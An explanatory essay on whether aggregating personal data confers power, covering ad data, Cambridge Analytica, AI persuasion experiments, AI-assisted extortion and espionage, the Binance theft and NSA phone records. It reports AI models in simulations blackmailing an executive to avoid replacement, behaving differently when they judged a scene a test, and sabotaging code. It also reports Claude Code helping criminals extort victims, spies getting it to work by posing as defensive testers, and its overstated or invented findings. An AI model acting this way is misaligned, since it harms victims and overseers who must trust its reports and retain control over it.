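Whether a company with a lot of data can increase its lead over its rivals depends partly on how much each additional record is worth. In the simplest case, the error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If 10% of people click on an ad, a sample of 10,000 measures that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, and a sample of a million to within 0.06. A company with a hundred times as much data has a tenth of the error, but the improvement may be too small to affect any decision.

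In a 2019 paper, Patrick Bajari and colleagues reported that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, but by less and less. Having more products in the same category made almost no difference. Forecasts also improved over the years by more than the amount of data explained, which suggests that better methods helped. The study covered product sales, so it provides only indirect evidence about profiles of people, but the Dutch birth predictions similarly levelled off after 100,000 people.

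The opposing argument is that data attracts users, who then supply more data. A search engine with more users records more of their choices among results, uses them to improve its ranking, and attracts still more users. The extra revenue also pays for better engineers and new products. Diminishing returns from data on any one search don't stop this process if people keep making new searches. Google has long said that about 15% of the searches it receives each day are ones it has never seen before, and even the largest company has little data on rare searches.

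An American court accepted much of this argument in 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. He found that the additional searches gave Google data that rivals needed to compete, and in 2025 he ordered it to share some of that data with them. Companies can also reuse data from one product in another. EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds* reports that Meta, which already used advertisers' data about people's activity elsewhere to select ads, has started using it to choose posts and shape its AI's answers. That may bring users back more often, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

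Both arguments can be right. Adding people to an already large data set may barely improve a prediction, but losing the users who keep it up to date would be very damaging.

### Fast analysis or exclusive access

Google and Meta could not run their businesses without fast analysis, because they choose ads in the moment it takes a page to load, billions of times a day. Better analysis still adds to their income, and PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* credits AI for part of Meta's growth in late 2025. We can't tell from Meta's own figures how large that part is. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more ads at a 9% higher average price, which accounts for its 22% revenue growth, but more users and a strong advertising market could also have raised both numbers.

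Access to people explains more of the wealth than speed does. Data brokers also use machine learning, but they have to guess people's ages from the websites they visit. Facebook asks people their age when they join, and Neumann and colleagues relied partly on Facebook's data to check whether the brokers and platforms were right. Neumann and Tucker, in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, found that a company's own demographic data, or the subject of the page, identified business technology buyers better than purchased audience segments did. Google and Meta have spent more than twenty years building services that people use every day, and their users provide new data each time.

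Even these companies depend on access that others can take away. Meta warns investors that it depends on data and mobile operating systems it does not control, and Apple's change in 2021 showed the risk. An AI system that stole a complete copy of Meta's records would have even less control. It could predict which ads people would click on, but it would have to buy ad space from Meta or another company with an audience. The copy would also not include purchases reported after the theft.

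## Political persuasion with personal profiles

Personal data helps Meta's advertisers mainly by letting them find people who are already close to buying something. Political campaigns similarly use data to find their own supporters and get them to vote. Changing someone's mind is harder, and the claim about aggregation holds only if knowing a great deal about that person makes it much easier. Researchers can test this by giving some people a message tailored to them and others a generic one, then comparing how much the two groups' opinions change.

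### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy belonging to the British company SCL, made political persuasion with personal profiles famous. It worked for Republican candidates in the United States, including Donald Trump in 2016, and advertised that it could target voters by personality. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, searched the firm's computers and sent its final conclusions to Parliament in October 2020.

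The personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who ran a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 300,000 people used the app and allowed it to read their Facebook data. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app read data about their friends, unless those friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz answers and the pages people had "liked" to predict the personalities of the users and their friends.

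In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell data to SCL, which eventually received records on about 30 million American voters. SCL matched these by name, date of birth and location to the voter files and consumer data it already held. Facebook had already changed its platform that April to limit what apps could learn about users' friends, but Kogan kept collecting data during the grace period.

The firm's marketing material promised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. The ICO's incomplete list of the firm's data sets includes one with 3,000 data points on 100 million people, and the others are smaller. Someone who appeared in all the main data sets would have had about 4,100 data points.

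The ICO found nothing unusual in the firm's methods. The firm's analysts mostly used free, widely available software, and their predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to train the models. Some of the firm's staff doubted its leaders' public claims. The ICO suspected that Kogan's data had helped target adverts in American campaigns, including the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish whether any particular campaign had used it. It found that the firm had played no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries. Because the investigation concerned data protection, the ICO did not try to measure whether the adverts had changed any votes.

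### Matching adverts to personality

The best-known evidence that such targeting could work came in 2017 from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. In the largest, they wrote some adverts for a beauty retailer to appeal to extraverts and others to appeal to introverts, and used people's likes to guess which type they were. People who saw adverts that matched their personality were 54% more likely to buy. However, only 390 of about 3.1 million people bought anything, so matching added roughly five purchases per 100,000 people.

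Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected that Facebook's advertising system chose who saw each advert, so people were not assigned at random. Each combination of advert and audience ran as a separate campaign, and the system may have found keener shoppers for some campaigns than for others. Matz and colleagues would then have mistaken this difference for an effect of personality. They replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Later studies avoided the problem by assigning each person to a message at random.

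### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose message A moves younger voters' opinions by 6 points and older voters' by 4, while message B moves them by 3 and 5. If the two groups are the same size, sending A to everyone moves opinion by 5 points on average. Sending each group its better message moves it by 5.5. In general,

gain from tailoring = E[max over *m* of τ(*m*, X)] − max over *m* of E[τ(*m*, X)]

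where τ(*m*, X) is the effect of message *m* on people with characteristics X. The first term gives each person the best message for them, and the second gives everyone the message that is best on average. When one message is best for everybody, the gain is zero, however much the campaign knows.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues measured the gain from targeting political adverts. They tested adverts on a large sample, used machine learning to work out which advert suited whom, and then tried the targeting on new people. When all the adverts argued for the same policy, targeting beat the alternative strategies by an average of 70% or more, although most of the advantage came from one of the two policies they tested. Targeting on more than one trait brought no further gain. The advantage was smaller when the researchers used targeting to choose which policy to promote to each person.

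Those researchers had to choose from existing adverts, whereas a language model can write a new one for each person. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write messages for some 8,600 people using what they had just said about their backgrounds and politics. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the untargeted ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stressed that they had tested one model and one way of instructing it, and that better methods might well succeed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) similarly reports that most of the AI messages shifted attitudes, by 2.5 to 4 points, but that tailored ones were not clearly better than a single generic message.

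*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) is more favourable to tailoring. In four studies, people rated political adverts as slightly more persuasive when the wording suited their personality. The researchers estimated that matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But this counts people whose rating of an advert crossed the midpoint of a five-point scale, which is a much smaller change than switching a vote. Ratings and behaviour often differ. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity.

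### Debates and conversations with AI

A conversation gives the persuader more chances to use what it knows. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. Without them, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, which was not statistically significant. The same facts did not measurably help human opponents.

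The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, and many reports took this as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive. In September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage of personalisation is still 49%, but the 95% interval runs from −3% to +128%.

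A far larger study found a small but clear effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

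The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they told the model how strongly the person agreed with the statement and why. They also trained some models on conversations that included such information along with details like age, ideology and party. In the third method, a second model used all this information to pick the most promising of at least twelve draft replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point with any method. Other changes mattered much more:

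| Change | Further movement of opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Training the model with ten times more computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about 5%. If the same proportion applied to votes, a campaign that won 10,000 votes with generic conversations would win about 460 more by personalising the conversations.

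The number of checkable claims a model made best predicted how persuasive it was, even though not all of those claims were true. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. Only 150 people debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details, and 150 when it did not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used more than 91,000 conversations to measure the effect of personalisation to within about 0.2 points either way. With 300 conversations, the margin would have been about 3.7 points. The debates could not have detected an effect as small as 0.43 points, so their result doesn't rule one out.

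Personal details may also have been more useful in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, whereas the later GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. Personal details can help a speaker who has time for only two arguments choose the right ones, but a speaker who makes 25 will probably include those anyway. The debaters also had to defend a side chosen at random, so GPT-4 could not learn their actual views from what they wrote. In an ordinary conversation, people reveal their views as they talk, so a model can adapt to them without a profile. Neither team tested these explanations directly.

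Newer models also seem to persuade mainly by making more claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with champion debaters in written conversations about British policy. Even after the debaters had about eight hours of coaching, the AI moved opinion 4.1 points further than they did. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead disappeared. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

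### Real posting histories and repeated contact

Most of these experiments used a few survey answers. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers used people's posting histories without their consent. Over four months, AI accounts posing as people replied to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them and give an award to comments that change their view. For some posts, a model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

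Personalised replies won the award 18.0% of the time and generic ones 16.8%. With only 478 posts divided among three kinds of reply, the margin of error on that difference is about eight percentage points. The system also reduced 100 of a person's old posts to five traits before writing the reply. Those posts might have shown which arguments had convinced the person before, but the model writing the reply was not given them.

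Only 2.7% of human comments won the award, but the AI had an unfair advantage over honest users. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that 43% of the AI's comments claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity. Reddit banned the accounts after the experiment became public.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested repeated conversations about personal relationships instead of politics. In it, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, another had access to earlier conversations, and a third had no information about the person.

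People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test at the end. After the first session, they were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version. The version with a memory had no stored memories yet, so the instruction to personalise may itself have put people off. Personalisation did lead people to share slightly more personal information as the days went on, which could help someone collect data even if it doesn't help them persuade.

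Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can also make it less persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one. If a wrong profile weakens a message as much as a right one strengthens it, tailoring helps only when more than 50% of profiles are right, and the data brokers' labels for sex were right less often than that.

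### GoLaxy's profiles of American politicians

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University drew attention to internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that uses AI for propaganda. The documents contain evidence of influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says the company had profiles of more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts and charts of government institutions that noted their political leanings and attitudes to China. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in either place.

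The documents also show that GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of Congress, more than a fifth of the total, and over 2,000 other American political figures and commentators. The Record reports that all 117 were Republicans, which the other accounts don't mention. It also describes a method much like Cambridge Analytica's, in which GoLaxy collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses a language model to write messages that fit each profile. These reports don't indicate that the American profiles contained private messages or other secret records.

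Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), and GoLaxy denied the claims. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security has since published the documents as an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

GoLaxy's collection of data on Americans is documented, but The New York Times reports that the company had not mounted a campaign in the United States. The idea that it was preparing one is an inference from the documents. None of the reports measures whether GoLaxy's messages changed anyone's mind in Hong Kong or Taiwan. Companies that sell influence have good reason to overstate it, as Cambridge Analytica did.

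### What nobody has tested

Amodei's AI companion gets to know a person over years, but participants in the longest of these experiments spent less than two hours with a chatbot. More contact could matter a great deal, because the effect of one conversation fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A companion could renew the effect every day, or people might tire of it and stop listening.

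None of the experiments gave a model anyone's private messages, medical history or bank statements. These records might reveal which arguments a person finds convincing, or which friend they trust. A persuader might then do better by winning over that friend than by improving the argument.

Private data might be more useful for choosing whom to talk to than what to say. Suppose that 10% of voters are open to changing sides, and a campaign can hold 100,000 conversations. If it picks people at random, it will reach 10,000 of these voters. With a list on which 30% are open to changing sides, it will reach 30,000, which triples its effect. These experiments compared messages, so they can't show whether private records would produce a list that good.

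The experiments are even less informative about what would happen if an aggregator concentrated on a few powerful people. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but they were paid survey-takers with little at stake. A minister who has defended a policy for years has heard most of the arguments against it and would suffer politically for changing course. Private records might show what the minister wants or fears. Someone who used that knowledge would be offering a bargain or making a threat, and either could work without changing the minister's opinion of the policy.

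## Theft and extortion with the help of AI agents

Criminals already use private records to make threats. Since 2025, they and state-backed spies have used AI agents to steal such records and sort through them for anything valuable. Much more is known about how these attackers broke in than about what they gained.

### Setting a ransom from stolen accounts

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The criminal copied files and threatened to publish them, but did not lock the victims' computers as ransomware gangs usually do.

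Claude helped with the break-ins, then pulled thousands of personal records from the stolen files and read the victims' financial accounts to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's own financial figures and number of employees, and mentioned regulations the victim might have broken. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from each victim, such as extorting the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, or threatening individuals named in the files. In one example Anthropic reconstructed, those individuals were a charity's largest donors.

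An attacker who combines an organisation's donor list, salary table and bank balance could guess what it fears and what it can afford. This is close to the aggregation described in the claim.

The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the criminal would have made $8.5 million. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists for victims, found that only 19% of victims paid in cases of pure data theft in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, about three of the 17 would have paid, for a total of roughly $240,000 to $1.6 million. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what a single trader made from the stolen press releases.

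It is also unclear whether Claude's analysis made the extortion demands more effective. A charity's financial records can show that it has $2 million in reserve, but not whether its board would rather spend the money on lawyers than on paying the extortionist. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts, which stopped that use of Claude but could not recover the stolen files.

### Why so few victims paid

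A Finnish case from before these tools existed better shows what secrets are worth to a thief. In 2018 Aleksanteri Kivimäki stole the patient database of Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company with about 33,000 clients. The therapists' notes mentioned affairs and suicide attempts, and some patients were politicians and police officers.

Kivimäki first demanded about €370,000 in bitcoin from Vastaamo, according to SecurityWeek's *Finnish Hacker Gets Prison for Accessing Thousands of Psychotherapy Records*. The company refused. In 2020 he began publishing records and wrote to the patients, asking each for €200 or €500. The courts convicted him of 20 completed extortions and 20,746 attempts, as Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hovioikeus kovensi Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-tuomion kuuteen vuoteen ja 11 kuukauteen* reports, so about one victim in a thousand paid. Even at €500 each, he would have made only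 €10,000. Other patients may have paid and kept quiet, but he would have needed 740 payments of €500 to match his demand to the company.

Few people have more sensitive records than psychotherapy patients, so embarrassment alone can't have been enough. A victim also has to believe that paying will prevent the harm. Suppose publication would cost the victim *H*, and the victim thinks its probability is *q* without payment and *r* with it. Paying a ransom *R* makes sense only if

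*R* < (*q* − *r*) × *H*

A patient might be willing to pay €5,000 for certainty that the notes would stay private, but believe that paying would lower the chance of publication only from 90% to 85%. Payment is then worth €250 to that patient, who would pay €200 but not €500. Kivimäki had already started publishing, and he eventually released information about all 33,000 people. Victims can't verify that a thief has kept no copies, so *q* − *r*, the amount by which paying lowers the chance of publication, is small for most stolen data.

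The theft let Kivimäki hurt tens of thousands of people but gave him almost no power to make them do what he wanted. About 24,000 people filed complaints with the police, and Vastaamo declared bankruptcy in 2021. Kivimäki's sentence is now six years and eleven months, and Finland's Supreme Court refused him leave to appeal in July (Korkein oikeus, 2026).

A more careful blackmailer could use an AI agent to find the few patients in the same database with the most to lose. The blackmailer could then keep the files private and ask a police officer among these patients for a favour instead of money. Successful blackmail rarely reaches a court, so the documented cases probably understate how well this works. But each additional target raises the risk of being caught. If each of 20 targets independently has a 10% chance of going to the police, the chance that none does is about 12%.

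### Models that used a secret to protect themselves

In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which AI models themselves committed blackmail. Each model managed email for an invented company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

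The usual objection is that the researchers contrived the scenario. They gave the model few other ways to stop the replacement, and they put the affair and the deadline close together in a handful of emails. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that this may have made blackmail an unusually obvious move. The model might also have treated the scenario as a story and played its part, but one result is evidence against that explanation. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

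The experiment shows that these models could recognise leverage and would use it. It can't show whether the threat would have worked, because nobody played the executive. The models also had to do hardly any aggregation, since both facts were in the same inbox.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic follow-up, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) also describe the dilemmas as fictional, though they say the problem had surfaced while the company was training Claude 4. Newer models may no longer resort to blackmail in this particular scene. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to test whether a prompting method would reduce blackmail, using Lynch and colleagues' scene and another in which a model could leak files to a competitor. The models refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scene they refused or hedged, and some ran out of space when they were apparently about to refuse,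 so there was no blackmail for the method to reduce.

The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Developers have known about the original scenario for more than a year and could have trained their models to handle it. Newer models still misbehave in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

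### Spies who had to check the model's findings

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage, and concluded that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

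The group's human operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, stopping for approval at important points. In one example, it spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by value to an intelligence service, and the operator then spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At that pace, one operator could supervise 24 to 96 such jobs in an eight-hour day.

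A quick review may not be enough, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the group had to check every result carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. The agent can catch a false password itself by trying it. Recognising that a "secret" is already public takes a search or an analyst who knows the field. There may be no simple way to test a conclusion drawn from many documents, such as which official is losing faith in the leadership.

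Anthropic did not publish an error rate, and today's models probably make things up less often than those of 2025. Outside experts also questioned how independent the AI had been. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the operation looked like a hybrid in which an AI coordinated the work under human direction. Another expert suspected that Anthropic had overstated the AI's autonomy, but found the need to correct invented findings believable.

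Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned the group's accounts as it found them. It believes the group had passed some of its access to other teams, which may have stayed inside the networks longer. It is not known what those teams learned there or whether it was useful to the Chinese government.

### More break-ins than the criminals could handle

By autumn 2026 many attackers no longer depended on a company that could ban them. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that attackers were combining security-testing tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks had disrupted some organisations and let intruders into others. According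 to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said the weaknesses were not new, but attackers were now finding them in minutes, when they might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Reuters asked 16 companies, most of them in cybersecurity, about their caseloads for a report published in The Business Times as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Most had seen large increases in October, many between 30% and 100%. Sophos and Huntress had seen no increase, and Rapid7 had seen more incidents but no more severe ones.

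One American company agreed to pay its extortionists, who replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. The gang could apparently break into companies faster than it could collect from them, as Amdahl's law would predict when only part of the work is automated. This limit may not last if negotiation is automated too. IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025) describes a criminal service that advertised a chatbot to negotiate with victims at any hour and in other languages. Getting victims to agree to pay is harder to automate, and the same article cites IBM's finding that refusals had risen by 4% in a year.

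State-backed groups also seem to have expanded their operations. The security company CrowdStrike said that a group allegedly working for Chinese intelligence had targeted hundreds of organisations since mid-October and breached several of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2025 campaign had about 30 targets. But these figures measure access, and the amount of important information that spies obtain may not have grown in proportion.

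### The Binance theft

The largest gain in these cases came from stealing money directly. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. That is about thirty times the combined gains of the two rings that traded on stolen announcements.

The hackers had been preparing for months. In June they got into the computer of an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the hackers may already have learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer. The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months* reports that he went through two rounds of interviews, one with a live video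 call, before he downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code.

On 20 October the hackers used that employee's computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take over the computers of two engineers on the wallet team. One engineer had permission to install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the hackers used this permission to reach the service that approves transactions, and emptied wallets for nearly four hours.

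Private information may have helped the hackers decide whom to deceive, but they profited by controlling that service. Stolen secrets are worth money only if someone will pay for them or trade on them, whereas the hackers needed no buyer or frightened victim because the system carried out the transfers as soon as they approved them. Nothing in Binance's published account suggests that the theft depended on reading large amounts of data quickly. AI or other automation may have helped more after the theft. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, in *Cyber Heist*, quote the analytics firm Chainalysis, which inferred from thousands of rapid transactions that the thieves were using automation to hide the money.

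Some companies that issue digital coins can freeze them, and Binance says about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets has been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility. The remaining $3.45 billion or so would equal roughly a tenth of North Korea's annual economic output, by South Korean estimates, and could pay for a lot of weapons. Binance survived the theft, the largest in the history of cryptocurrency. It covered its customers' losses, and within five days it had replaced 98% of the missing assets and begun to reopen withdrawals. It also says it blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during 2026.

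### What a thief can't reach

Breaking into a company's computers reveals only what those computers can read. Messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the phones of the people in a conversation hold the keys. A thief who broke into the service's computers would find scrambled text and perhaps some metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. Guessing a 256-bit key at a billion billion attempts per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

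It is far easier to break into a phone and read the messages there. One phone also exposes the messages other people send its owner. A thief who controlled a random 10% of phones could read 19% of conversations between two people and 65% of conversations in groups of ten, because access to any participant's phone is enough. But breaking into phones on this scale would be hard to hide, and the manufacturer can fix the flaw the thief used once someone notices it.

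With help from people, attackers can reach systems that have no internet connection and records that exist only on paper. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010, probably reached them on a USB stick. A thief also has to get the files out of such a system. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* mentions a recent AI-assisted breach of the CIA and other American agencies that did not reach their most critical information. It doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that the agencies keep this information on separate networks.

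A much stronger hacking AI would weaken both of these protections. It could get around encryption without breaking the mathematics if it found new flaws in phones faster than manufacturers could repair them. It might also discover that a supposedly isolated network has a forgotten connection, or trick an employee into carrying something in. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It was more cautious in its 2026 annual report, where it judged that AI was more likely to extend existing techniques than to find brand-new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Yet the week before the report came out, governments and companies had been working on urgent security updates for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, because researchers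 had used AI to find two critical flaws in it. Defenders used the AI first in that case, but a state that kept such discoveries secret could read a great deal before anyone noticed.

Better hacking helps less with knowledge that nobody has written down, though a hacked phone can still record a conversation in the same room. A negotiator may never tell anyone their lowest acceptable price, and a minister may never voice private doubts. A model can guess at these from other evidence, but the thief then has no document to check the guess against.

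People who expect someone to read their messages can also write fewer of them, although this has drawbacks. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a house without a telephone or internet connection and communicated by courier. His orders travelled slowly, American intelligence found the house by following a courier, and the lack of a telephone and internet connection made it look more suspicious. Some of the information an aggregator would most want does not exist yet. For example, an officer who has not decided whether to support a coup may not know what he will do until the order comes.

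## The American phone-records programme

From 2006 a secret court ordered phone companies to hand over Americans' phone records every day to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, so that it could search them for terrorists. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, then investigated it with access to classified files, making the programme the best-documented official test of bulk collection. The board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the programme worked and what it achieved.

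### How analysts followed a chain of contacts

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on President Bush's authority. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Certain companies then sent the NSA nearly all their call records. This metadata included the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not the callers' names or what they said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

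Analysts could search these records only by starting from a "seed", a number that one of 22 officials had approved on reasonable suspicion that it was linked to a terrorist group. The software then showed every number that had been in contact with the seed, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

The extra steps could reveal links that a suspect's own records did not. If a suspect often called two people, for example, those people's records might show that they also called each other whenever one of them had spoken to the suspect. That would give investigators a reason to look at them first.

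Such chains grow quickly. If everyone has *k* contacts and no two people share any, *h* steps lead to *k*ʰ people. The Board assumed 75 contacts each, which gives 5,625 numbers after two steps and more than 420,000 after three. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, so by this estimate its results would have covered more than 120 million numbers. Real chains grow more slowly because people share contacts, and the NSA removed some numbers that very many people call. In January 2014 President Obama limited searches to two steps, which by the same estimate made each result 75 times smaller.

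### Twelve success stories

After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance programmes had contributed. The Board examined the twelve that involved the phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven cases, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects, but the FBI had nearly always obtained the same details by other means. In the other five, the records indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts.

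One of the twelve was a plot to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. More than 100 agents from its Denver office worked on the case. The phone records produced only one concrete result, a number belonging to one of Zazi's accomplices. The FBI already knew about the accomplice and did not arrest him until January 2010, so getting the number quickly made no apparent difference.

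The programme's best result was the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between a number in San Diego and a Somali number used by the armed group al-Shabaab. The FBI discovered that the San Diego number was Moalin's and reopened an old investigation into him. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending the group about $8,500. This was the only time in seven years that the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, and he was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal, though it upheld the convictions.

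Bulk collection had advantages over asking a phone company for one suspect's records. A request could take days and usually revealed only direct contacts, and companies had to keep records for only 18 months. The NSA could search five years of records almost instantly. But in the four urgent investigations in which it quickly passed numbers to the FBI, the information did not help stop an attack. President Obama's review group had already concluded in December 2013 that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

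### The agencies' defence

Two of the Board's five members disagreed with its assessment of the programme's value. One of them, Elisebeth Collins Cook, argued that the records helped investigators decide which leads to follow and gave them "peace of mind" when they found no American connection. If a foreign plot has no American contacts, the FBI can assign its agents to something else, which can matter a great deal during an emergency.

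A search that finds no contacts is reassuring only if the database would have shown any that existed. In February 2014 officials told The Washington Post that the NSA was collecting less than 30% of Americans' call records because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones. If a suspect had made one call to an American, a database holding a random 30% of calls would miss it 70% of the time. The NSA had other sources on international calls, so the real risk of missing such a call may have been smaller.

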